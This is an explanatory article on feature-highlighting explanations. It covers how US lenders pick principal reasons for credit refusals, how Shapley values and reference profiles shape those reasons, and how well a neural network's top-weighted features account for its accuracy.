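# Feature-highlighting and principal-reason explanations: do a model's top-weighted features reflect how it behaves?

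## What a feature-highlighting explanation is

A feature-highlighting explanation accounts for a model's output by naming a few of the features the model used. A feature is any quantity the model works with, either an input, such as an applicant's income, or a number that a neural network computes internally, which engineers call a deep feature. US lenders have long sent such explanations to people they refuse credit, and engineers make similar lists when they look for faults in neural networks.

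*Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the PredictionsPlot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 1,000 German loan applications. The model predicts a loan's chance of success from seven features: its size, duration, interest rate and purpose, the number of people responsible for repaying it, and the main client's sex and age. For one applicant, a young man who wanted a fairly large loan over a long period, the model predicted a 48% chance. A bank that refused him on that basis might give the size and duration of the loan as its reasons.

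Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, built classifiers that sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. The classifiers use BERT, a language model from Google, which turns each sentence into a long row of numbers, called deep features. A final linear layer, the decision layer, combines these into a score. To see how the classifier works, an engineer can list the few deep features with the largest weights in that layer and label each with the words that raise or lower it. One deep feature in the study rises with "marvel" and falls with "failure".

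In both cases someone gets a short list of features, and it is not obvious what the list is supposed to show about the model. Naming size and duration doesn't tell us whether the young man's score would have been just as low if only those two features had been unusual. It also doesn't answer the separate question of whether he would have got the loan if those two had been ordinary and everything else had stayed the same.

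### Principal reasons and counterfactual explanations

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) introduced the term "feature-highlighting explanation" for any explanation that points the person affected to specific features that mattered to the individual decision. What counts as mattering can differ between types of explanation, and they discuss two types.

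Principal reasons are the main factors behind an unfavourable credit decision. US law requires the creditor to state them in a letter called an adverse action notice, which rarely gives more than four. The reasons tend to be vague. A typical one is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, even lets a creditor write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

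A counterfactual explanation states which feature values led to a decision and what other values would have led to a different one, with everything else held constant. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Ideally, the explanation changes the values as little as possible, and so describes the nearest hypothetical applicant whom the model would treat differently. But Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single nearest one.

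Principal-reason and counterfactual explanations have different aims and can pick out different features of the same case. Principal reasons tell the applicant what counted against him, while a counterfactual explanation tells him what to do next. Barocas and colleagues connect principal reasons with procedural justice, the idea that a person deserves to know which factors dominated a decision about him, whether or not he can change them. Suppose the young man's age had lowered his score more than any other feature. Age would be among the principal reasons. A counterfactual explanation would more usefully name the duration of the loan, which he can change, but he might never learn from it that his age had hurt him.

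Firms like both types for much the same reasons, of which Barocas and colleagues count five. The model can be as complicated as the firm wants. The firm does not have to publish it, which protects trade secrets and makes the system harder to game. The applicant gets something concrete, either a justification or an instruction. Software can generate the explanation without anyone having to think about the case. And the result appears to comply with the law in both the United States and Europe. (Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals with the EU's data protection regulation in view, while holding that it contains no legally binding right to an explanation.)

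A short list of reasons reveals much less than the whole formula, which an applicant could use to game the model. Rousseeuw points out that if the young man could see how the whole formula applied to him, he might be tempted to state that the loan was for a used car, ask for fewer months, and get his mother to fill in the form. Those changes would raise his predicted chance of success from 48% to 89%.

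### Weights and contributions

To see what "most important feature" could mean, it helps to start with the simplest sort of model. A linear score multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s(x) = a + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

It is tempting to read importance straight off the weights. Rousseeuw shows why this fails with a formula for a car's horsepower:

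$$\text{horsepower} = 2.466 \times \text{top speed} - 13.13 \times \text{length} + 0.063 \times \text{displacement} - 206.9$$

Top speed is measured in miles per hour, length in metres and engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Length has by far the largest weight. But an extra metre of length lowers the prediction by only 13 horsepower, while an extra 1,000 cubic centimetres of displacement, an ordinary difference between two cars, raises it by 63. Measuring length in centimetres instead would shrink its weight to 0.1313 without changing any prediction.

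The usual remedy is to divide each numerical feature by its standard deviation, so that all of them vary on a similar scale. That deals with the units. It still does not explain any one prediction, because the effect of a feature on a particular case depends on the value it takes there as well as on the weight. What one wants for a single case is the feature's contribution, which Rousseeuw measures from the average:

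$$c_j = w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the average value of the feature in the data. In his model of fuel use, the average car weighs 1,562 kg, and a car of 2,000 kg gets a contribution of about 0.005 gallons per mile from its weight. A car of average weight gets a contribution of zero from its weight, however large the coefficient. The contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the car's prediction and the average prediction. In a logistic regression, the same holds for the underlying score, which a fixed curve then converts into a probability.

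A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all its cases, while a local explanation describes one output, so the two can highlight different features. In the German loan data, the contributions of loan purpose vary more widely than those of any other feature, which makes it the most important feature globally. But it contributes almost nothing for an applicant whose purpose has a roughly average effect, and a local explanation for that applicant should leave it out. A local explanation for the first applicant in the data would cover a woman in her sixties who wanted a small, short loan to buy a television. Her predicted chance of success was over 90%, and the high interest rate was the only feature that lowered it.

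A refusal letter is a local explanation. The engineer's list of heavily weighted deep features is a global one, since the weights are the same for every sentence. The definition that Barocas and colleagues gave concerns individual decisions, so when Wong and colleagues apply the term to a network's heaviest weights, they carry it over from one decision to the model as a whole. The step seems reasonable to me as an analogy—

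but evidence about global lists does not automatically carry over to refusal letters, or the other way round.

How much a short list leaves out depends on how many features the model uses. A decision layer is dense if nearly all the deep features have nonzero weight in it, and sparse if most have zero weight. In the standard image classifier that Wong and colleagues examined, the dense layer uses 2,048 deep features for each class. A list of ten leaves out more than 2,000 of them, whereas it would leave out only two if the layer used twelve.

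Many models have no single set of weights to read. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented LIME, a program that produces a short weighted list of features for a single input and works with any model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can use. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a list that fits the model well near one input may fit it badly elsewhere.

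One of their examples is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. For one post, LIME's list included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The list was useful because it showed what the classifier had picked up. A list of theological terms would have looked more convincing but would have hidden the fault.

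The question is whether a feature-highlighting explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. This is separate from whether a human reader finds the explanation plausible.

### Three claims behind one list

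An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that a bare list of features does not make one. A lender or engineer who provides such a list might mean that the named features suffice for the prediction, so the model would have produced the same output from them alone. They might mean that the prediction depends on those features, so it would have changed without them. Or they might mean that the features account for the gap between this case and some reference, such as the average applicant.

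The keep-only test checks the claim of sufficiency by running the model on the highlighted features alone to see whether the prediction stays the same. The removal test checks the claim of dependence by running the model without those features to see whether the prediction changes. Both tests need a way to handle the missing features, such as deleting words from a text, giving an applicant average values, or setting weights in a decision layer to zero.

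Even when a score is linear, some of the three claims can be true while others are false. For example, an applicant might score 3.0 points below the average applicant, when the pass mark is 1.0 point below the average. The refusal letter names three features that together contribute −1.6 points, and the other features together contribute −1.4.

- Keep the three named features and give the others average values. The applicant is 1.6 points below average and still fails, so the named features suffice for the refusal.
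- Give the three named features average values and keep the others. The applicant is 1.4 points below average and still fails, so the refusal does not depend on the named features.
- Compare contributions. The named features account for 1.6 of the 3.0 points, a little over half the gap.

If the model used only the three named features, the disagreement would disappear. Those features would reproduce the score exactly, the applicant would pass without them, and they would account for the whole gap.

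In nonlinear models, features can also interact. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. If both are adverse, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, even though either is enough to cause it. They also consider two factors that do harm only in combination, so correcting either one removes the whole effect. Whoever writes the list has to decide how to credit a joint effect, because calling a feature "important" doesn't specify how.

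*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports a test on German credit records with 20 features. The researchers took the three features that two common methods, LIME and SHAP, ranked highest for a prediction, and checked whether changing just one of them could alter the outcome. None of the top features could do so in more than half of cases, and often the figure was below 30%. The top-ranked feature could alter the outcome more often on loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Because the tests changed one feature at a time, they don't show whether changing the top three together would have altered the outcome. They do show that a high rank is poor grounds for telling an applicant that changing that feature alone would have been enough. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise finds that many common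 methods don't reliably identify which features are sufficient or necessary. It treats the two properties as complementary, since each gives an incomplete answer.

The claim about a gap depends on the choice of reference. SHAP belongs to a family of methods based on Shapley values, which divide the difference between one output and a reference output among the features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the usual version as answering why the model gave this output instead of its average output, and notes that there may be no possible case that has the average output. The answers change with the reference, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) points out that a feature's share can even switch sign. An income of $50,000 counts against an applicant if the reference is an approved applicant earning $60,000, but in her favour if the reference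 is a typical applicant earning $45,000. Both statements are true of the same model and the same person, so a list of this kind is incomplete unless the reader knows which reference was used.

Wong and colleagues tested whether a short list of features reflects how the model behaves. They cited the credit industry's principal reasons as an example of explaining a model by its most prominent features, and tried the same approach on networks that classify images and text. For each network, they used a dense and a sparse decision layer over the same deep features. They measured each layer's accuracy over a whole test set using only the five or ten features with the largest weights, and then using only the remaining features.

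## How principal reasons are picked from a credit model

### What US law asks for

The lists that Wong and colleagues took as their precedent go back to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since Congress amended it in 1976, the Act has required creditors to give their principal reasons for refusing an application. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit and refusals to increase it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of a complete application, and the notice must give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. According to the regulation's wording, as reproduced in a forum post on BankersOnline, it is insufficient to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

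Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the creditor may name only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must name a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. It need not say how a factor, such as "length of residence", counted.

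No rule sets the number of reasons, but lenders customarily give at most four, consistent with the CFPB's remark that a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant. The interpretation forbids lenders from omitting a principal reason but doesn't define how much a factor must matter to count as one, so the ban has little force until the lender chooses how to rank factors.

Some decisions combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline and the officer then refused the application. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must name that fact. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the creditor to disclose up to four key factors behind any credit score it used, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Copying those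 factors into the notice does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about lenders that use complex algorithms. In Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to these lenders. The bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, as part of a batch of 67 guidance documents. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy notes in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not dispute the content of the documents. The duty still applies to lenders because it rests on the statute and the regulation.

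On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the April rule left the notification requirements in place, and the CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action among the subjects covered. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 dropped denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must collect.

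Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups and others filed the first in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

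The change matters less for notices than it might seem. Congress wanted creditors to explain their decisions partly because it expected this to reduce discrimination, and Shanklin and colleagues observe that the requirement mainly deters deliberate discrimination. That remains illegal, even when a lender intentionally uses neutral-looking criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, as the text quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* shows.

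Two laws passed in 2024 set comparable requirements. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not be a ranked list. Colorado's law on high-risk AI, as originally passed, was closer to the federal notice because it required the principal reason or reasons for an adverse decision. Lawmakers have since revisited both laws and postponed their main duties.

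### Two ways to read reasons off a scorecard

The CFPB does not prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but it describes two that it accepts. Both suit a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. That average can be for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or for all applicants.

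A hypothetical scorecard has four factors: utilisation (the share of available credit the applicant is using), length of credit history, inquiries (recent requests by lenders to see his file) and income.

| | Utilisation | History | Inquiries | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 30 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 115 |
| Average near the pass mark | 45 | 28 | 35 | 44 | 152 |
| Shortfall from that average | 15 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 37 |
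| Average of all applicants | 50 | 42 | 37 | 46 | 175 |
| Shortfall from that average | 20 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 60 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are utilisation and inquiries when the applicant is compared with people near the pass mark, but history and utilisation when he is compared with all applicants. In this example, people who only just pass also tend to have short histories, so a short history hardly distinguishes him from them, although it sets him well apart from applicants in general. A letter with four reasons would list the same factors under either comparison, in a different order.

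Neither letter shows the applicant what would have got him the loan. Suppose the pass mark is 150. If he raised his points for utilisation and inquiries to the averages for applicants near the pass mark, he would have 140 points and still fail. If he raised his points for history and utilisation to the averages for all applicants, he would have 157 and pass, but a longer credit history takes years to build.

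The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. A lender that uses its own method has some leeway, because the two comparisons can disagree about the leading reason and its results need to be similar to only one of them.

### When features interact

The subtraction in the table works because each factor earns its points separately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a utilisation of 85%. A conventional scorecard assigns this the same value, called its weight of evidence, whether the file is fifteen years old with no late payments or two years old with recent ones. The value reflects how common that level of utilisation is among people who default relative to people who don't. In more complex models, the effect of utilisation can depend on the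 rest of the file. When features interact in this way, no single number of points belongs to utilisation alone.

Suppose a model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an applicant defaults and the probability that he does not. A higher score means a higher risk of default. Compared with some approved applicant, a short history alone raises the score by 1, and high utilisation alone raises it by 1.5. Together they raise it by 5, and it is unclear how much of that increase is due to the short history.

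If we start from the approved applicant and switch to the short history first, history adds 1 and utilisation adds the remaining 4. If we switch utilisation first, it adds 1.5 and history adds 3.5. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. With more features there are more possible orders, and a lender could move a factor up or down the list by choosing the order.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

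In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo proposed settling this by averaging over all the orders. In the example above, history gets 2.25, the average of 1 and 3.5, and utilisation gets 2.75, the average of 4 and 1.5. The two shares add up to 5, as they should. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

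The lender first combines closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into groups that each count as one factor. Next it chooses a reference profile, a real or hypothetical applicant whom the model would approve. It then calculates how much each group contributes to the difference in log-odds between the declined applicant and the reference. The groups with the largest contributions become the principal reasons.

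These contributions are baseline Shapley values. Write $G$ for the set of $m$ groups, and $v(S)$ for the model's log-odds when the groups in $S$ have the applicant's values and all others have the reference's values. The contribution of group $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq G \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in log-odds when group $k$ switches from the reference's values to the applicant's, after the groups in $S$ have switched. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those groups come before $k$. With three groups, the change gets a weight of 1/3 if $k$ switches first, 1/3 if it switches last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second. In a model without interactions, the bracket is the same for every $S$, and the formula reduces to the subtraction used for a scorecard.

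The calculation runs the model once for every possible combination of the applicant's values and the reference profile's values. That takes 32 runs for five groups and 1,024 for ten features. Nair and colleagues consider it manageable for up to about 20 features, or roughly a million runs. They reject LIME here because the reference profile may be too far from the declined applicant.

They illustrate the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features. They took the range of each feature from credit bureau data but invented the correlations between the features and their relation to default. They trained a neural network on the data and set it to refuse anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. Their reference profile, which sets each feature to its 75th percentile, has a default probability of 1.6%.

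One declined applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4%, and his log-odds were 3.24 above the reference's. After grouping, 59% of that difference came from the age of his credit history, 36% from inquiries, and the rest from balances and utilisation. A two-reason notice would name credit age and inquiries, which seems a fair account of the difference.

But the applicant wants to know why he missed the cutoff, which is only a small part of that difference. The cutoff, a default probability of 25%, corresponds to log-odds of about −1.10, and his were −0.88, so he missed approval by 0.22. The procedure therefore mostly explains why he was not a far better applicant than he needed to be. Either of the two named factors looks large enough to have made up the 0.22 by itself, but he could not learn this from the percentages.

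Shanklin and colleagues show that, among all lists of the same length, a list chosen in this way contains the factors with the highest average contribution to the gap between applicant and reference. The lender can therefore defend the list as an account of the gap, but would need a separate check before claiming that the named factors are sufficient for the refusal or that the refusal depends on them.

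Nair and colleagues also want the model itself to meet two conditions. First, its predictions should move in a sensible direction, so that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. They imposed this on six of their ten features. Second, its predictions should change gradually. If they jump in steps, two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff and receive quite different scores, and the researchers see no way to explain such a decision to the applicant who scores worse. This second condition counts against the common practice of building scorecards that sort continuous features into bands, and to a lesser degree against models built from many decision trees.

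### Choosing the reference profile

The formula works with any reference, so a lender needs a separate reason for choosing one. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use an applicant with the best or nearly the best value of every feature, and suggest that a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable. They also consider the approved profile closest to the declined applicant, which is what a counterfactual explanation would describe. But the boundary between approval and refusal is only an estimate from data, and each applicant would have a different reference, which a lender may find hard to explain to customers. A variant of this approach changes only the features that the applicant can most easily improve.

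Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who just qualified. One of the CFPB's two example methods makes that comparison. The comparison also suits the notice's educational purpose, which is to show people where they fell short so they can improve their record or correct mistakes in it. The 75th-percentile profile in the Wells Fargo illustration does not fit this argument well, though the same procedure would work with a profile closer to the pass mark. The CFPB's other example method goes against the argument, because it uses the average of all applicants, which may have little to do with the standard for approval. The argument is about what makes a good notice, and a lender can comply with the regulation without following it.

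A lender that accepts the argument must still choose which applicants to compare a declined applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov tested two ways of choosing in a simulation. (Agus Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) They compared each declined applicant with 50 others whose scores were just on the passing side of the cutoff, and averaged the baseline Shapley values over the 50 comparisons. They picked the 50 either at random from everyone in that narrow band or by similarity to the declined applicant. They counted two people as similar if the model's decision trees often sorted them into the same final branches.

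The largest contribution to one simulated applicant's score gap changed with the comparison group, although his file and the model stayed the same. He had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of his available credit. When he was compared with the random sample, delinquency contributed most to the gap. When he was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like his, and whose average utilisation was 27%, revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts) contributed most.

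The random sample shows that people who just pass usually lack a delinquency like his. The similar sample shows that some people pass with one if they use less of their credit. For an applicant who cannot undo a missed payment, the comparison with similar people seems more useful. But if a lender always compared applicants with similar people, the most damaging entry in a file would tend to cancel out, because the people in the comparison would have it too. The official interpretation specifies the average of applicants near the pass mark and doesn't mention similarity, so using the random sample is the safer reading.

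### Grouping related features

Credit files contain many measures of the same thing, so a lender that switches them one at a time can create applicants who could not exist. Suppose the declined applicant owes $9,000 on a limit of $10,000, a utilisation of 90%, and the reference has a utilisation of 10%. Switching only utilisation produces someone who owes $9,000 on a limit of $10,000 but has a utilisation of 10%. The model will return a score for this person, but the score is not reliable. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch balance, limit and utilisation together as one block. Nair and colleagues also group strongly correlated features, because mixtures of their values may lie outside the range of the data, where the model is unreliable.

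Grouping can also change the reasons. A second declined applicant in the Wells Fargo illustration had a predicted default probability of 85.8%. These were the four largest contributions before grouping:

| Feature | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1.850 |
| Total amount past due | 1.712 |
| Age of credit history | 1.565 |
| Accounts late in the last six months | 0.984 |

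A notice limited to two reasons would have listed late accounts and the amount past due, which both describe late payment. When Nair and colleagues grouped the three measures of late payment, the group contributed 4.476 and credit age contributed 1.785. A two-reason notice would then list late payment and credit age, so the applicant would learn of a second, separate problem.

The three separate contributions for late payment add up to 4.546, while the grouped contribution is 4.476. The contribution of credit age also rose, although that feature did not change. Both differences arise because grouping reduces the number of possible feature orders, which slightly shifts the averages. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a lender cannot in general get a block's contribution by adding up the values that standard software reports for its individual features. The shift is too small to matter in this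 example, but with stronger interactions it could reverse the order of two reasons.

Grouping features into blocks can leave the specific reason for a denial unclear. If the revolving-credit block contributes most, the lender still does not know whether to write that the applicant's utilisation was too high, his balance too large or his limit too low. It must add a step to choose among them, or describe the block so broadly that the notice may no longer be specific. Blocks also do not rule out every implausible combination of values. Sudjianto and Burakov keep each block internally consistent but do not check whether, for example, the applicant's credit history is plausible alongside the reference's loans.

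### Dividing a joint effect

Averaging over orders divides a joint effect fairly between the features that cause it, but a fair division may not produce a useful notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where it does not. A short credit history and high utilisation raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other features.

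History adds nothing in the half of all orders where it switches before utilisation, and 4 in the half where it switches after. Its baseline Shapley value is the average, 2, and utilisation has the same value. A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

Yet if the applicant could correct only one factor, correcting his history or utilisation would help him most. Either would lower his log-odds by 4, compared with 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If he was 3.5 above the cutoff, correcting his utilisation would have got him the loan, but correcting only one of the two factors named in the notice would not. And if the credit bureau had recorded his utilisation wrongly, the notice would have given him no reason to check it.

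The example depends on how many reasons the notice gives and on the applicant correcting only one factor. If the notice gave four reasons, the lender would name all four factors, and the only harm would come from their order. If the applicant fixed both of the named factors, his log-odds would fall by 5.5, more than if he fixed history and utilisation together. The best pair to fix is delinquency and one of the two interacting factors, which would lower his log-odds by 7. Neither the Shapley ranking nor a ranking by single corrections would identify that pair.

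It might seem that a lender should simply rank factors by how much each would improve the score if corrected alone. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this fails when an applicant has two factors that would each trigger the same penalty alone. The ranking gives no credit to either, and the notice could omit the entire cause of a refusal. Baseline Shapley values cannot tell this situation from the previous one. Take a penalty of 4 in each case:

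| When the penalty applies | Baseline Shapley value of each factor | Fall in log-odds if one factor is corrected | Fall if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if both factors are adverse | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| If either factor is adverse | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Applicants in the upper row need to hear about one of the two factors, and those in the lower row about both.

A similar problem affects conditional weight of evidence, the measure that Sudjianto and Burakov study. It is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one part of an applicant's file when the rest is already known. If people with the same remaining file default 10% of the time, and the applicant's revolving credit raises that estimate to 20%, the odds go up by a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. If a file records the same delinquency in two places, each entry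 adds nothing once the other is known, so each has a conditional weight of zero, even though the delinquency is strong evidence of risk. Sudjianto and Burakov say that the measure does not supply adverse action reasons. It describes what a feature reveals about default, whereas a notice has to explain how a particular model scored the applicant compared with those who passed.

Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement for the Shapley ranking, but they hold that a lender using it should explain why shares of a gap ought to decide which reasons an applicant sees, since the regulation does not require this and the educational purpose sometimes counts against it. The lender could at least find the troublesome cases with little extra computation. To compute baseline Shapley values, it must already run the model on every combination of the applicant's and the reference's values, including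 those in which only one feature group takes the reference's values. The difference between each of these single-group scores and the applicant's own score is the effect of correcting that group alone. If that effect differs greatly from the group's Shapley value, the group is interacting with others, and a person should review the notice before it goes out.

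## What happens when a network keeps only its heaviest features

A lender who gives four reasons from a ten-feature credit model has named much of what the model uses. But a neural network's decision layer can combine hundreds or thousands of deep features, so a list of five or ten leaves out nearly all of them. Wong and colleagues kept only the heaviest features in some tests and removed them in others to find out whether such a list still describes how the network behaves.

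### The networks and the tests

The image classifiers were ResNet-50s, a common design with 2,048 deep features. Some sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Others sorted pictures of places into the ten categories of Places-10, such as "river", "volcano" and "hotel room". Each task had a standard network and a "robust" one, which was also trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The text classifiers used BERT, with 768 deep features. One classified film reviews by sentiment, and the others detected toxic, obscene or insulting comments on Wikipedia.

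The researchers ranked the deep features by the absolute value of their weights in the decision layer. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each dense or sparse layer labelled correctly using only the heaviest features (the list), only the rest, and all of them.

| Task and network | Features in list | Chance | Dense: list only | Dense: rest | Dense: all | Sparse: list only | Sparse: rest | Sparse: all |
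|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 10 | 0.1 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 74.03 | 69.78 | 10.84 | 72.24 |
| ImageNet, robust | 10 | 0.1 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 61.23 | 45.82 | 19.83 | 59.99 |
| Places-10, standard | 10 | 10 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 10.00 | 77.40 |
| Places-10, robust | 10 | 10 | 76.10 | 76.40 | 80.20 | 76.60 | 40.20 | 77.80 |
| Film-review sentiment | 5 | about 50 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 50.92 | 90.37 |
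| Toxic comments | 5 | 50 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 83.33 | 82.33 | 50.00 | 82.47 |
| Obscene comments | 5 | 50 | 50.03 | 50.00 | 80.41 | 72.39 | 50.00 | 77.32 |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 50 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 72.72 | 75.80 | 50.00 | 77.14 |

The chance column matters because 55% is poor on a text task but respectable on ImageNet, where a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. Chance is exactly 50% for the comments because the researchers drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments for each category's test set. They did this because most Wikipedia comments are harmless, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would often have scored above 90% on the original data.

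The paper does not explain how they took features out. The simplest way is to set the unwanted weights to zero and leave the others alone. In the code that Wong and Santurkar (2021) published as *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers*, the decision layer works on standardised features, so its score for a class is

$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data. Setting $w_j$ to zero then has the same effect as giving every case the average value of that feature, which is also how one might neutralise a factor in a credit model.

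Standardising also deals with the problem of units, which made length look so important in the horsepower formula. This may not apply to the dense columns, however. The paper describes the dense layer as the network's standard one, but in a helper file in the code, "dense" is the name of the least restricted of a series of refitted layers. If the researchers tested the original layers, some features may have had large weights only because their values were small.

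### Results for the dense layers

The sentiment classifier is the clearest case of the heaviest features failing to reflect how a model behaves. With only its five heaviest features, its accuracy is 53.10%, barely better than guessing, and removing them lowers its accuracy only from 91.51% to 91.28%. An engineer who took those five features as the basis of the classifier's judgements would be wrong to think that they are enough to produce its accuracy or that it depends on them.

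For the toxicity classifier, the five listed features are again insufficient on their own, giving 55.35%, but the other 763 features give only 57.87%. The engineer could therefore truthfully claim that the classifier depends on the five features, though they work only in combination with features that the list omits.

For obscene and insulting comments, both halves of the dense layer score 50%, or within a few hundredths of it. A classifier that gave every comment the same answer would score exactly 50.00% on a balanced test set. This seems a much more likely explanation for a score of exactly 50.00% than random guessing, which would usually land slightly above or below. The published code balances the validation and test data but not the data used for fitting, so the layer's constant term would lean towards "harmless", and that lean may decide every case once most of the features are removed.

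We can't tell from the reported accuracies whether the five features carry little information or whether removing the others merely shifted the scores. Suppose that the five features alone gave harmful comments scores between −3 and −1, and harmless ones scores between −6 and −4. With the cutoff at zero, the classifier would call all of them harmless and reach 50% accuracy. With the cutoff at −3.5, it would classify every comment correctly. Either way, the model does not make its usual predictions from the five features alone, so the claim that they are sufficient fails. But this doesn't show that the five features have nothing to do with toxicity.

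An appendix extends the tests to twelve comment classifiers, covering six categories of harmful comment for each of two models, one of which was trained to be less biased. With only the five heaviest features, the dense layers score between 50.00% and 57.87%, and nine of the twelve score exactly 50.00%. For general toxicity, the model trained to be less biased scores 91.61% with all its features, 50.00% with only the top five and 83.26% without them. This is closer to the sentiment result than to the other toxicity classifier's result.

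On ImageNet, the standard network scores 74.03% with all its features, 58.46% with only the top ten, and 55.22% with only the rest. Since chance is close to zero, the top ten keep about 79% of the accuracy above chance, compared with about 7% for sentiment. An engineer who studied only those ten would learn a good deal about the network but still miss much of how it works. The other features also provide much of what the ten do.

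Keeping only the heaviest features can affect dense image classifiers very differently, even on one set of images. Of the three ImageNet networks in the appendix, the robust one reaches 28.99% accuracy with those features alone, which is less than half its full accuracy and less than it achieves with the remaining features. A wider standard network classifies 72.42% of test images correctly with only its heaviest features, 77.07% with all features, and 48.75% without the heaviest ones.

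### The Places-10 exception

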